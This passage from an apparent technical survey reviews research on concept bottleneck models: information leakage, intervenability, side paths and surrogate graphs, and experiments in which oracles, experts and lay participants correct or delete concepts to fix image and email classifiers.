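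Missing concepts make leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues also simulated a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was yes if at least two were true. They jointly trained a model with only two of the concepts. It ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent for a network given the true values of those two concepts. The model's two named values also contained information about the third concept. Adding a spare, unnamed value did not reliably remove that information from the other two. The fitted model also made one concept look more important than it was, which would mislead anyone adjusting its weights.

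In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021), models graded knee arthritis from one concept at a time. The jointly trained models had a typical error of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, while predictors given the concept's true value had an error of 0.59 to 0.80. The joint models had the lower error for all ten concepts, so they must have been using other information from the x-ray. With all ten concepts at once, the true values gave an error of only 0.16, against 0.42 for the joint model. Accurate corrections could therefore reduce the error a lot, provided that the model uses the concepts as named.

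Margeloiu and colleagues also traced which pixels mattered for each concept in the bird data. For "wing pattern", the pixels covered the whole bird, even in a model whose two parts were trained separately. They caution that the tracing methods may not work well on these models. But *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) likewise describes models that could predict a concept such as bill length without that part of the bird being visible. A likely reason is that all training pictures of a species have the same concept values, so a detector can recognise the species and infer the bill length from it.

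*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage as a model's accuracy above the maximum possible from the true concept values. One test used eight broad clothing concepts. "Tops", for example, covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so the true values allowed only 60 percent accuracy. An ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91 percent, but its accuracy fell towards 60 percent as the researchers replaced its concept values with the true ones.

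### Intervenability, and a defence of leakage

A model can therefore be accurate and still respond badly to corrections. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, define a measure of how well it responds, which they call intervenability:

intervenability = average of [L(ŷ, y) − L(ŷ′, y)]

Here L is the loss, a measure of the error, y is the true answer, ŷ is the model's prediction, and ŷ′ is its prediction after someone edits the concept values. A positive average means the edits help.

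In the earlier arthritis example, the radiologist removed a false bone spur, which lowered the predicted severity from 1.8 to 0.8. If the true severity is 0.8 and the loss is the squared error, the loss falls from 1 to 0, and the case adds 1 to the sum. If the radiologist instead removes a real spur when the true severity is 1.8, the loss rises from 0 to 1, and the case subtracts 1. When each edit changes the loss by 1, the average is positive only if good corrections outnumber bad ones.

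Laguna and colleagues allow the edited values to be either the true ones or the ones the person believes are true. A model's intervenability therefore depends on the editor, and a model that improves with perfect corrections may get worse with those of a tired radiologist. The formula covers corrections to individual cases; for a permanent edit, the equivalent would be the average difference in loss between the unedited and the edited model on later cases.

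*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, although most researchers regard it as a fault to remove. Its reason is that a list of concepts is rarely complete, and a model confined to an incomplete list has to ignore useful information. In a test with only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified the species in 48 percent of pictures. A model with 500 additional unnamed values identified it in 73 percent, and also did better on average as the number of corrected concepts increased.

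Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation has to divide into a part that a correction changes and a remainder that it leaves alone. The remainders together, R, must contain whatever the picture X reveals about the answer Y beyond the true concepts C:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

where I(Y; X | C) is the information X adds about Y once C is known. The part that a correction changes must also contain what the concept itself reveals about the answer, and the rest of the representation must not duplicate it. The cat-and-dog classifier fails this test, since setting fur to 1 wipes out the extra clue along with the old value.

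Training a model to meet the second condition directly is hard. Espinosa Zarlenga instead adds a penalty for wrong answers the model gives when all its concepts have their true values. With this penalty, the model's five most heavily weighted inputs for each species included, on average, 4.3 of the five that the model without leakage relied on most. Without the penalty, the leaky model shared 2.0. Two models without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5.

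This is good evidence against the claim that leakage always spoils corrections, though Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models became almost impossible to correct when concepts were missing, and that changed data can make corrections to leaky models much less effective. It is weaker evidence about permanent edits, because the penalty prepares a model for true corrections to single cases, not for the loss of a concept. Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the worry that leakage helps models exploit spurious correlations, arguing that all neural networks have this problem. But the worry matters to an editor, because a spurious correlation is the usual reason for deleting a concept such as foliage.

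### Side paths and surrogates

The 500 unnamed values in that test formed a side path around the named concepts, like the second predictor in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' hybrid version. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) explain that a side path raises accuracy, but the concepts no longer account for everything the model uses. If the furniture classifier had a side path and someone deleted "dog", retraining it on the old photographs might even strengthen that path's response to dogs.

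An editor should therefore find out how much of the work the side path does. Havasi and colleagues estimate the share of the relevant information that the concepts contain:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

A value of 1 means that the picture adds no information beyond the concepts, so the model needs no side path. Kalampalikis and colleagues measure how much the concepts and the side path each contribute to the model's predictions. When nearly all of the contribution comes from the side path, changing a concept doesn't affect the answer. They found that randomly switching off the side path during training made a model rely more on its concepts, and that corrections then improved its accuracy more.

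The method also lets a person draw a graph of the only connections through which concepts can influence the answer. In the clothing test, this removed the leakage but reduced accuracy from 91 to 57 percent. Adding a side path raised accuracy to 92 percent. The side path's output varied a lot for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts could not identify, but hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which they could. An edit to a concept would probably have its full effect on trousers and a much smaller effect on shirts, and the graph would not show this difference.

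A graph may also describe a different model from the one in use. Some methods train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network's answers, and draw the graph from that. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, cite a warning by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that two models can give the same answers by different means. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, similarly criticize DiConStruct, a program that builds a causal graph to explain an existing network, because its graph may not match the network's outputs.

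Suppose that every training photograph with trees also has grass in it. The network relies on the grass and the surrogate relies on the trees, yet they agree on every photograph. If someone deletes the trees from the surrogate's graph, the network will keep relying on grass until further training changes it, and whoever designs that training will be trying to remove the wrong cue. Comparing the two models' answers on these photographs cannot reveal the mistake. A better check is to paint the trees out of some photographs and see whether the network's answers change as the graph predicts.

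Laguna and colleagues avoid the surrogate by editing the network's own internal numbers. They train a small predictor, called a probe, to predict the concepts from one of the network's layers. When a user changes a concept, a program searches for numbers close to the layer's original ones from which the probe predicts the new concept value. The rest of the network then computes its answer from these numbers. But a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, and editing that information doesn't change the answer. Laguna and colleagues therefore train the network to respond to such edits, which made the edits considerably more effective. This training also changes the network slightly, so the user is no longer correcting the original one.

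### What an edge means

Edges need more interpretation than concepts because a line between two names can stand for several kinds of relation. In the school-bus and cheetah graphs, it stands for a spatial relation. Deleting the edge between a cheetah's body and the position of its tail means that the tail may point anywhere, a judgement that anyone familiar with cats can make. The body and the tail both still count as evidence.

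In Xu, Nguyen and colleagues' *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), edges represent learned correlations, and the model mixes each concept's value with those of its neighbours. Suppose two concepts are linked only to each other, with an edge weight of 1. If we ignore a later nonlinear step, one round of mixing replaces both values with their average. If the model starts with 0 for "wings" and 1 for "feathers", both become 0.5. If a user first corrects "wings" to 1, both become 1. Without the edge, each concept keeps its own value.

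This spreading saves work when related concepts are wrong together, but it causes errors in unusual cases. Fur and tails usually go together, so raising "fur" for a Manx cat, a breed that often has no tail, would also raise "tail". Deleting the edge between "fur" and "tail" would prevent this error but remove a connection that is useful for most other animals.

Accuracy is weak evidence that such an edge is right. On the bird data, the model scored 73.8 percent without a graph, 77.1 percent with a learned one, and 77.7 percent when Xu and colleagues substituted a graph of 50 concept pairs that ChatGPT had suggested. One learned edge joins "a loud, harsh cry" to "a raucous call". The link makes sense, but a photograph can't show a call, so the model's values for both concepts must depend on something else in the picture.

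In Dominici and colleagues' model, an edge from one concept to another means that the model uses the first to work out the second. Their example is a model that infers smoking from lung cancer and then a heart attack from smoking. The edge from lung cancer to smoking describes the model's reasoning correctly, and lung cancer is good evidence that someone smokes. An editor who knows that smoking causes cancer might still reverse that edge.

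Setting a concept by hand in this model also cuts the edges that lead into it. Dominici and colleagues used such cuts to block every path between two concepts, and the effect of one on the other fell to exactly zero. This follows from the design, since the first concept can affect the second only through those paths. In ordinary concept bottleneck models and a variant with richer concept representations, the same procedure left between 98 and 106 percent of the effect. However, each concept also has its own input from the picture. After someone cuts the edge from "attractive" to "wearing lipstick", the facial features that led the model to predict "attractive" can still influence "wearing lipstick" directly.

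De Felice and colleagues want edges to represent causes in the world. Coughing and smoking both help to predict lung cancer, but a graph in which both point to cancer could lead someone to think that treating a cough lowers the risk. Someone editing a causal graph has to know what causes what, which is much harder than recognising a cheetah.

Their own method first looks for edges in data, then has a language model check the doubtful ones using documents on the subject. For a graph of protein interactions with 17 true edges, the data alone led to 17 mistaken edges, and the language model reduced this to 7. For a weather-forecasting graph with 66 true edges, the number of mistakes was 22 before the check and stayed at 22 after it. The final model was about as accurate with the learned graphs as with the true ones, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the mistakes.

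One of their experiments tested the effect of removing a wrong edge. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones. All the odd digits in the training pictures were green, but in the test pictures all the even ones were. The method found an edge from colour to oddness in the data, and the language model correctly removed it. The edited model still failed on the test pictures, because the part that detects concepts had also learned to depend on colour. Accuracy reached about 90 percent only after the researchers corrected the concept "number". Removing the edge still helped, since models that had kept it gained less from the same correction.

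### When an edit should help

These results suggest four conditions for a successful edit, and each has a counterpart in rule bases.

| Condition | How it can fail in a concept model | How it can fail in a rule base |
|---|---|---|
| The concept means what the editor thinks it means | Its value contains leaked information | "Significance" had two meanings in MYCIN |
| The edit reaches everything that produces the unwanted behaviour | A side path or a correlated concept has the same effect | Another rule reaches the same conclusion |
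| The rest of the system works without the deleted part | The other weights are too small, like those on the table's legs | Another rule needs the deleted rule's conclusion |
| The editor's belief holds where the system will be used | A new hospital prints no labels on its x-rays | Digital replaces a cabinet |

The third condition is usually harder to meet in a network. Experts assigned certainty factors to most MYCIN rules one at a time, and deleting a rule did not make the other rules' factors less meaningful. Training sets a network's weights together. The weight of 1 on "legs" was right only in combination with the 2 on "dog" and whatever weights "sofa" had. The graph does not show how each weight depends on the others, and an expert on tables has no reason to know.

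Rules interact in ways that the terms of a weighted sum do not. A MYCIN rule could affect whether another rule several steps away applied, as when the new rule in Davis's demonstration stopped RULE184 from applying. In a weighted sum, deleting "dog" lowers the "table" score by 2, and only in pictures with a dog. Among those pictures, the answer can change only where "table" was ahead by no more than 2. An editor can list every such picture in a collection before making the edit, much as SEEK counted the diagnoses that depended on Rule 72. If the edit involves retraining, or the concepts feed into one another, that list is no longer reliable, and the editor has to run the changed model to find out which answers it gets wrong.

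## Experiments in which concepts are corrected one case at a time

Correcting a concept in a single case avoids the hidden effects of retraining, but it can still go wrong if the person enters a wrong value or the model responds badly to a correct one. Most experiments have tested only the model's response, because they use a program, called an oracle, that looks up the true concept values and enters them. Far fewer experiments have used people, and those have found much smaller benefits.

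### Corrections from an oracle

When Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, they used an oracle, a program that replaced predicted concepts with the true values, and the model's answers became more accurate. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ordinary concept bottleneck model needed about 13 corrections per picture to go from about 68 to 90 percent accuracy on the bird data, which would be a lot of work for a person.

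An oracle also has an advantage on birds that no person has. All pictures of a species share the same concept values, so Koh and colleagues' oracle can enter "striped chest" for a bird with its back to the camera. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) instead used the original labels for individual pictures of 25 of the species. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6 to 70.6 percent in a single training run, but the model still misclassified almost three birds in ten. Part of an oracle's success on birds probably comes from values that nobody could have seen in the photograph.

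Researchers have tried to make each correction improve accuracy more. A common method is to start with the concept whose predicted value is closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. Singhi and colleagues added a small network that updates the remaining concepts after each correction. If a user confirms that a bird has white wings, for example, the network may raise the value for a white belly, but it never overwrites what the user entered. In some tests this cut the number of corrections needed to reach a given accuracy by over 70 percent. The network learned only from true corrections, so a user's mistake would presumably spread to related concepts.

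Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, point out that even true values had increased the error of some models. They blame the training, in which models get no practice with corrected values and no incentive to use them well. In their method, a program corrects T concepts during training, and the training procedure penalises wrong answers both before and after the corrections:

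loss = (L_before + γᵀ × L_after) / (1 + γᵀ)

γ is at least 1. If γ is 1.1 and the program makes five corrections, γᵀ is about 1.6, so an error after the corrections counts 1.6 times as much as one before. With ten corrections, it counts 2.6 times as much. Models trained this way gained more from an oracle's corrections than the alternatives did, and were about as accurate without corrections. But they were trained only with corrections that were always right, which prepares them poorly for an editor who makes mistakes.

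### Correct labels that spoil right answers

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, counted the collateral errors that corrections caused. Their model compares a picture's concept values with those it associates with each class name. The researchers raised the model's values by a fixed amount for the concepts that an object-detection program had labelled as present in each picture, and left the other values unchanged. They also tried larger increases, and tried replacing all the values with the program's yes-or-no labels.

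| Change to the concept values | Accuracy on birds | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.46% | – | – |
| Small increase | 83.16% | 60.67% | 9.92% |
| Twice the small increase | 77.22% | 61.12% | 17.82% |
| Four times the small increase | 71.74% | 59.43% | 24.46% |
| Replace every value with its label | 58.64% | 54.44% | 40.07% |

There were 5,790 test pictures, so the small increase fixed about 827 wrong answers and spoiled about 439 right ones, more than half as many. Larger increases fixed hardly any more errors and spoiled many more right answers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals, the small increase raised accuracy from 81.74 to 87.06 percent. It fixed 41.08 percent of the errors and spoiled 2.67 percent of the right answers.

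As a control, Shi and colleagues shuffled the labels so that each picture had as many raised concepts as before, but the wrong ones. Accuracy was 53.54 percent on birds and 81.08 percent on ImageNet, both lower than with no change. The improvement therefore depended on which concepts they raised.

Still, the labels may have revealed the correct class. For each training picture, the researchers had the detection program look only for concepts on a list for the picture's true class. It might look for thorns in a picture of a rose, but not for wheels. If they labelled the test pictures the same way, raising the labelled concepts would push the model towards the right class whatever the picture showed.

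Another of their tests suggests that this happened. On ImageNet, removing every concept that the program had not been asked to look for was alone enough to raise accuracy from 81.91 to 86.46 percent, nearly as much as the small increase did. Shuffling the labels removes this hint as well as the labels' meaning, so the control can't rule out the hint's effect. An editor who doesn't already know the answer might gain much less.

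Replacing every value did the most damage. Shi and colleagues explain that yes-or-no labels discard how strongly the model detected each concept and mark anything the program missed as absent. A person who rushes through a list of concepts could do similar harm by leaving a box empty for a concept they never looked for.

### Robots with unfamiliar feet

Skirzyński and colleagues wanted to know why corrections fail. This is hard to find out from real photographs with doubtful labels, so they generated pictures of two invented types of robot, Glorps and Drents. A rule known to the researchers determined each robot's type from body parts such as the head, feet and knees. An ordinary neural network without concepts classified 88 percent of the robots correctly.

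They then gave a concept bottleneck model the seven concepts in the true rule and had three editors correct it: an oracle, a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80 percent of the time, and a language model that was given the pictures. The editors made corrections only for robots where a correction was fairly likely to change the model's answer.

| Editor | No corrections | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
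|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The expert's first correction helped, and further ones undid part of the gain. With three or more, the corrected model was less accurate than the ordinary network. The probable reason is simple. If an editor is right about a concept with probability a and the model with probability m, replacing the model's value changes the expected share of right values by

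a − m

The model did no better than chance at detecting whether a robot had knees, so its accuracy m was about 0.5, and an expert with accuracy a = 0.8 raised it by 30 percentage points. On a part that a model gets right 95 percent of the time, the same expert would lower accuracy by 15 points.

The language model was also right about 80 percent of the time overall, but it too could only guess about the knees. Its corrections slightly lowered the edited model's accuracy, while the expert's raised it. When the researchers swapped only the two editors' answers about knees, the results swapped as well. An editor's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful the corrections will be, because their usefulness depends on whether the editor is good at the concepts the edited model is bad at.

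The researchers also tested the models on robots that differed from those in the training pictures. The robots have ten kinds of feet, five pointed and five flat, and the training pictures contained only six of the ten. One model had a single concept for whether feet were pointed or flat. A second had a separate concept for each of the six kinds, as it might if people had listed the concepts from the training pictures. Among the test robots, 40 percent had one of the other four kinds. Even after an oracle corrected every concept, the second model was right about only 77 percent of these, compared with 92 percent of the rest. For the unfamiliar feet, the correct value of all six foot concepts was "no", and the model had no concept that the oracle could use to mark them as pointed or flat. The model with the single concept got 91 percent of the unfamiliar robots right.

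Three other designs let extra information from the picture reach the answer, but none of them beat the ordinary network on this test. In one, a probe fitted to the robots with unfamiliar feet could read the shape of those feet from the model's internal numbers with 99 percent accuracy. The model's last step had learned only from familiar feet and made little use of that information. An expert-system engineer could have added a condition to a rule, but a person who can only correct values has to work with the concepts already on the list.

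A permanent edit can also reduce how much later corrections help. Someone who notices that both types of robot can have knees might require that knees never count against a robot being a Glorp. In the true rule they do count against it, so this requirement set the weight on knees to zero. The model became more accurate when tested without corrections, because it no longer relied on a concept it could only guess. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 percentage points instead of about 8.

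### Concepts that a program wrote

People's labels are expensive, so some developers let a program choose the concepts or label the pictures. Skirzyński and colleagues found that corrections usually made such models worse, in tests that included robots and photographs of skin lesions. On the skin lesions, correcting all seven clinician-labelled concepts raised accuracy from 69.0 to 83.8 percent. A model with program-made concepts started at 69.7 percent, fell to 60.0 percent with up to two corrections, and was at 68.8 percent when all its concepts were corrected. On the 25 bird species, correcting all the program-made concepts reduced accuracy from 84.8 to 44.5 percent.

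To find out why, they corrected the robot models with the models' own answers. If a model gave "round head" a value of 0.7, they entered "yes", which agrees with the model. Accuracy on the robots they corrected fell by about as much as it had with the true values. The models had been relying on information leaked through the exact numbers, and any correction removed it, right or wrong. A developer could run this test with little effort before letting anyone correct a model.

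### The cost of checking

An oracle works for free, but a person's time may cost more than the improvement is worth. Skirzyński and colleagues measured this with completed Sudoku puzzles. A model decides whether a board is valid from 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. If it isn't certain enough, it passes the board to a person, who checks some of the concepts. The researchers calculated

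work saved = share of boards the model answers − average share of concepts a person checks

The model had to be right about 99 percent of the boards it answered. With legible digits, it saved 79.8 percent of the work without any checks and 81.9 percent with up to three checks on each board it passed on. Past a certain point, further checks took more work than they saved. When a person checked everything, the saving was 74.5 percent, though this figure varied widely between training runs.

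When the digits were hard to read, the model's accuracy on a single concept fell only from 97.5 to 92.3 percent. But because each board has 27 concepts, the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25 to 59 percent. The work saved without checks fell to 58.8 percent, and three checks per board brought it back to 66.6 percent. When the list of concepts is long, even an accurate detector has many chances to be wrong, and a person has more to look through.

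### Clinicians and blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested concept corrections made by people instead of an oracle. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed the same ten images of skin lesions. Each lesion was either melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model offered a diagnosis and values for 22 concepts, including standard terms such as "plaque" and "scale". A clinician could move a slider to change any value and see whether the diagnosis changed. The model diagnosed seven of the ten images correctly.

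Seven of the twelve clinicians made 93 changes in total. Furby and colleagues class 48 of them as attempts to correct an error, because the clinician changed the concept once and moved it close to "absent" or "present". In the other 45, clinicians chose an in-between value or moved the same slider repeatedly, which looks more like exploring how the model worked.

The changes maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept values but did not improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered a diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighed the concepts differently from the clinicians, who were correcting details that had little effect on its diagnoses. Leakage could have had the same effect.

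Clinicians who changed something made the right diagnosis 78.6 percent of the time, and those who changed nothing did so 78.0 percent of the time. Both figures are higher than the model's 70 percent, but every clinician worked with the model, so the study can't show whether it helped them.

Clinicians agreed with the model's first diagnosis 82 percent of the time when they changed no concepts, which was more often than was warranted, and 66 percent of the time when they changed at least one. Furby and colleagues take this to mean that making changes helped clinicians judge how far to trust the model. It is at least as likely that clinicians used the sliders when they already disagreed with it.

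All these results come from a very small group. Two of the clinicians made almost 60 of the 93 changes, so the findings about corrections depend heavily on their habits. There were also only ten images, so one unusual lesion affects a tenth of the diagnoses.

The same researchers ran a larger study with 104 people who played blackjack while a model suggested moves. Its concepts were features of the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. Of the 52 players who could change concepts, 23 did so. In one group whose model often misread the cards, players who changed concepts chose the best move 84 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for those who could have but didn't. In the corresponding group with an accurate model, players who changed concepts did slightly worse than those who didn't. Across all groups, changing concepts had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.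 Corrections can help only when the model has made a mistake, and these groups were too small to measure how much they help.

### Emails and sparrows

The best evidence about people who correct a model's concepts comes from Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. In one experiment, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two similar species of sparrow a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items, of which the model classified eight correctly. The researchers assigned people, largely at random, to one of four kinds of help. The model used six yes-or-no concepts, which people in one group could switch on or off with a click.

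| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People did better with the model's answer and concepts than with no help, and slightly better than the model's own 80 percent. But the last two rows are almost the same, so being able to correct the concepts gave no measurable benefit beyond seeing them.

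About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 with the emails and 30 of 86 with the sparrows). Without those 30, accuracy on sparrows rises to 86 percent, significantly higher than the 79 percent accuracy of people who saw only the model's answer. Bogani and colleagues take this as evidence that interaction helps. However, the comparison removes the least active people from one group and leaves their counterparts in the other. The researchers reply that motivation is unlikely to explain everything, because the same exclusion made no comparable difference with the emails. Even so, the 86 percent is not statistically significantly different from the 82 percent accuracy of people who could see the concepts but not change them.

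People classified sparrows correctly 88 percent of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79 percent of the time when they changed none. For emails, the figures were 82 and 83 percent. The sparrow result is promising, but people chose when to make changes, and may have done so when they were looking more closely or when a feature was easy to see.

The model's mistakes may also have misled people. When it misclassified a sparrow, people who could change its concepts were right 60 percent of the time. People with no help were right about roughly 70 percent of the sparrows that the model misclassified, a figure inferred from their accuracy of 73 percent overall and 74 percent on the sparrows that it classified correctly. This difference is not statistically significant either, but it could arise because people who are shown a wrong answer have to overcome it before they can correct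 anything.

### How many changes were corrections

In both experiments, people could evidently tell wrong concept values from right ones to some extent. With emails, they changed 22 percent of the wrong values and 9 percent of the right ones. With sparrows, the rates were 33 and 5 percent. But a model usually has many more right values than wrong ones, so even at a low rate, needless changes can outnumber corrections.

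Let w be the share of values that are wrong. With emails, the share of changes that are corrections is

0.22w / [0.22w + 0.09(1 − w)]

This is more than half only if w is more than 0.09 / (0.22 + 0.09), or 29 percent. For sparrows, the threshold is 0.05 / (0.33 + 0.05), or 13 percent.

The calculation works only if the rates apply to single concepts and not to whole emails or pictures, and the totals are consistent with this. Each person saw 60 values, six for each of ten items. People made an average of 6.87 changes with emails (11 percent of the values) and 9.62 with sparrows (16 percent). Each percentage lies between the two rates for its experiment, as it should if the rates apply to single concepts.

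Bogani and colleagues do not give the share of wrong values in the items people saw, but their other figures allow two estimates. One comes from the detector's results on the full set of test items. These imply that about 10 percent of the values were wrong for emails and about 38 percent for sparrows. The other comes from the number of changes. For emails, solving

6.87 = 60 × [0.22w + 0.09(1 − w)]

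gives a w of about 19 percent, and the same method gives about 39 percent for sparrows.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Share wrong above which most changes are corrections | 29% | 13% |
| Estimated share wrong | 10–19% | 38–39% |
| Estimated share of changes that were corrections | 21–36% | About 80% |

So most changes to the sparrows' concepts were probably corrections, while most changes to the emails' concepts probably introduced errors. If 10 percent of the email values were wrong, a typical person would have seen 6 wrong values and 54 right ones, corrected about 1.3 of the wrong ones and changed about 4.9 of the right ones to wrong. The edited list of concepts would then have been less accurate than the model's original.

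The estimate for sparrows may be too favourable. Two of the researchers checked the pictures by hand and found at most two wrong values on any sparrow the model had classified correctly. If those sparrows averaged fewer than about 0.8 wrong values each, most changes to them were needless. Some needless changes were also deliberate. The instructions invited people to click on a concept to see whether the model's answer would change, and a person who does that isn't claiming that the value is wrong.

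People also missed most of the errors, leaving 78 percent of the wrong values unchanged with emails and 67 percent with sparrows. This is partly because a third of them changed nothing, but the others still missed about half of the wrong values with sparrows. An oracle misses none of the errors it is told to correct, so its results are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what people will achieve.

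### Vague concepts

Bogani and colleagues suggest that the concepts for emails were too vague. They defined one, "operational tone", as an informational, procedural, technical or organisational style, whereas a sparrow has a "striped chest" if dark stripes are visible on it. When two of the researchers labelled the items independently, they agreed on 90 percent of the values for sparrows but only 74 percent for emails. Language models had produced the email labels in the original data, so some of the changes counted as needless may have been reasonable disagreements with those labels.

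Experts in the 1980s had trouble stating rules. Correcting a single case seems to avoid this problem because the person only has to say whether a condition holds, but some of the difficulty remains when the concept is vague. To decide whether an email has an operational tone, people first have to decide what the phrase covers, and two sensible people may disagree. They may find it easier to judge whether the email is a fraud, in which case asking them about the concept instead makes their task harder.

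Vagueness is only one possible explanation. Even perfect corrections would hardly have helped with emails. Replacing the model's own concept values with the labelled ones raised its accuracy on the test emails only from 92.3 to about 93 percent, compared with a rise from 81.4 to 100 percent for sparrows. The people were also more familiar with emails than with sparrows, so they needed less help. To find out how much vagueness matters, researchers would have to give people the same emails with clearer concepts.

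Clear concepts aren't enough either. The clinicians worked with standard medical terms, but their corrections still did not improve the model's diagnoses. Corrections may work better when the person making them is the authority on the answer. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier document recommender whose recommendations improved by 20 to 47 percent when users edited its concept values. Presumably those users knew what they wanted to read, and nobody else could have given more accurate values.

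## Experiments in which people permanently edit an image classifier

People who correct a classifier case by case have to look at every picture, and in the experiments with emails and sparrows, people left most of the wrong values unchanged. A permanent edit requires only one decision, for example that cats have nothing to do with keyboards. Few experiments have let people make such edits. In the best one, 30 people deleted concepts from models with known flaws, and the deletions helped considerably. The evidence for editing a graph and then retraining the network is weaker, mainly because extra training can improve a network without any edit.

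### Thirty people and nine planted flaws

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built nine small five-class image classifiers and planted a spurious correlation in one class of each. For one classifier, every training picture of a keyboard also showed a cat, but no test picture of a keyboard did. Other pairings included cars in snow, couches with cats, and televisions with fireplaces.

The participants were volunteers who worked in machine learning or researched it. For each classifier, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete. They were asked to remove concepts that might stop the model from working well in the real world, such as those that seemed unrelated to the class. They saw no accuracy figures until the end. On average, they spent 34 seconds on each classifier and deleted 3.65 of the ten concepts.

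The researchers compared these edits with three alternatives. The first deleted the same number of concepts at random from the same ten. The second, an oracle, used the test results to delete the concept whose removal helped most at each step. The third trained the model further on pictures like the test pictures. The table gives accuracy on the affected class for five of the nine classifiers and the average for all nine.

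| Affected class and planted object | Unedited | Random deletion | People's deletions | Oracle's deletions | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard, cat | 52.0% | 41.2% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 98.0% |
| Car, snow | 62.0% | 65.1% | 77.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| Couch, cat | 68.0% | 70.1% | 75.1% | 88.2% | 92.0% |
| Television, fireplace | 42.0% | 42.8% | 45.9% | 48.3% | 88.0% |
| Painting, lamp | 58.0% | 57.9% | 60.7% | 63.5% | 52.0% |
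| Average of all nine | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |

People's deletions raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average, while random ones lowered it slightly. People did better than random deletion on all nine classifiers, so the improvement depended on what they knew. They beat the oracle on three, which is possible because the oracle chooses the best deletion at each step, and this need not lead to the best combination.

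The improvement ranged from 27 points for keyboards to 3 for paintings. For televisions, even the oracle gained only 6 points, while further training added 46. That classifier's main problem was evidently something that deleting concepts could not fix, so poor judgement doesn't explain the small gain people made. For couches, the oracle gained 20 points and people only 7, so better choices would have helped.

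All 30 people improved average accuracy across the nine classifiers, but only eight people improved all nine, and four improved fewer than six. Someone who edits just one model therefore has a real risk of not improving it.

### What the deletions did to other pictures

Accuracy on the affected class says nothing about collateral errors in the other four, but the researchers also give accuracy over all five classes. Each test set had 50 pictures per class, so the affected class made up a fifth of it. If nothing else had changed, a gain of 9.97 points in that class would have raised overall accuracy by

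9.97 / 5 ≈ 1.99 points

The actual rise was 1.94 points, from 80.27 to 82.21 percent. The other four classes therefore lost less than a tenth of a point on average, and their combined accuracy did not change by more than about half a point in any classifier. Newly correct classifications may have offset new errors, but a large hidden loss is unlikely.

The study did not measure another kind of collateral error, the edited model's mistakes on keyboards with cats, which the original model had learned to recognise. The test pictures of the affected class never contained the planted object.

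All nine classifiers also had a planted flaw, and the instructions led people to look for one. The experiment therefore can't show how often people would damage a sound model by deleting concepts that only looked irrelevant. The flaws were extreme, since the planted object appeared in every training picture of its class, and most of the flaws took only common sense to spot. A radiologist looking for a weak spurious correlation among real signs of disease would have a harder job.

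### Deleting the right concept is not always enough

In a separate experiment, the researchers already knew which concept was spurious and deleted it themselves. They did this in ten cases. In one, a model that had learned tables from pictures with dogs had to recognise tables in pictures with cats. Deletion alone raised average accuracy by 2 to 3 points, from about 66 percent. Rescaling the remaining weights to their old total produced most of the gain, bringing accuracy to 75 percent.

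In three of the ten cases, deleting the spurious concept lowered accuracy. One model had learned to recognize keyboards from pictures that also contained dogs, and deleting "dog" reduced its accuracy on keyboards with cats from 62 to 58 percent. This is probably because the "dog" direction also responds somewhat to cats, so it had been helping the model slightly in recognizing those keyboards. After rescaling, none of the ten models was less accurate than before the edit.

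In real post-hoc models, a concept's value can be negative, so deleting a concept can help a picture that doesn't contain it, unlike deleting "dog" in the furniture example. If a picture of a keyboard without a cat has a "cat" value of −0.5, and "cat" has a weight of 2 for "keyboard", the concept lowers the "keyboard" score by 1. Deleting "cat" removes that penalty.

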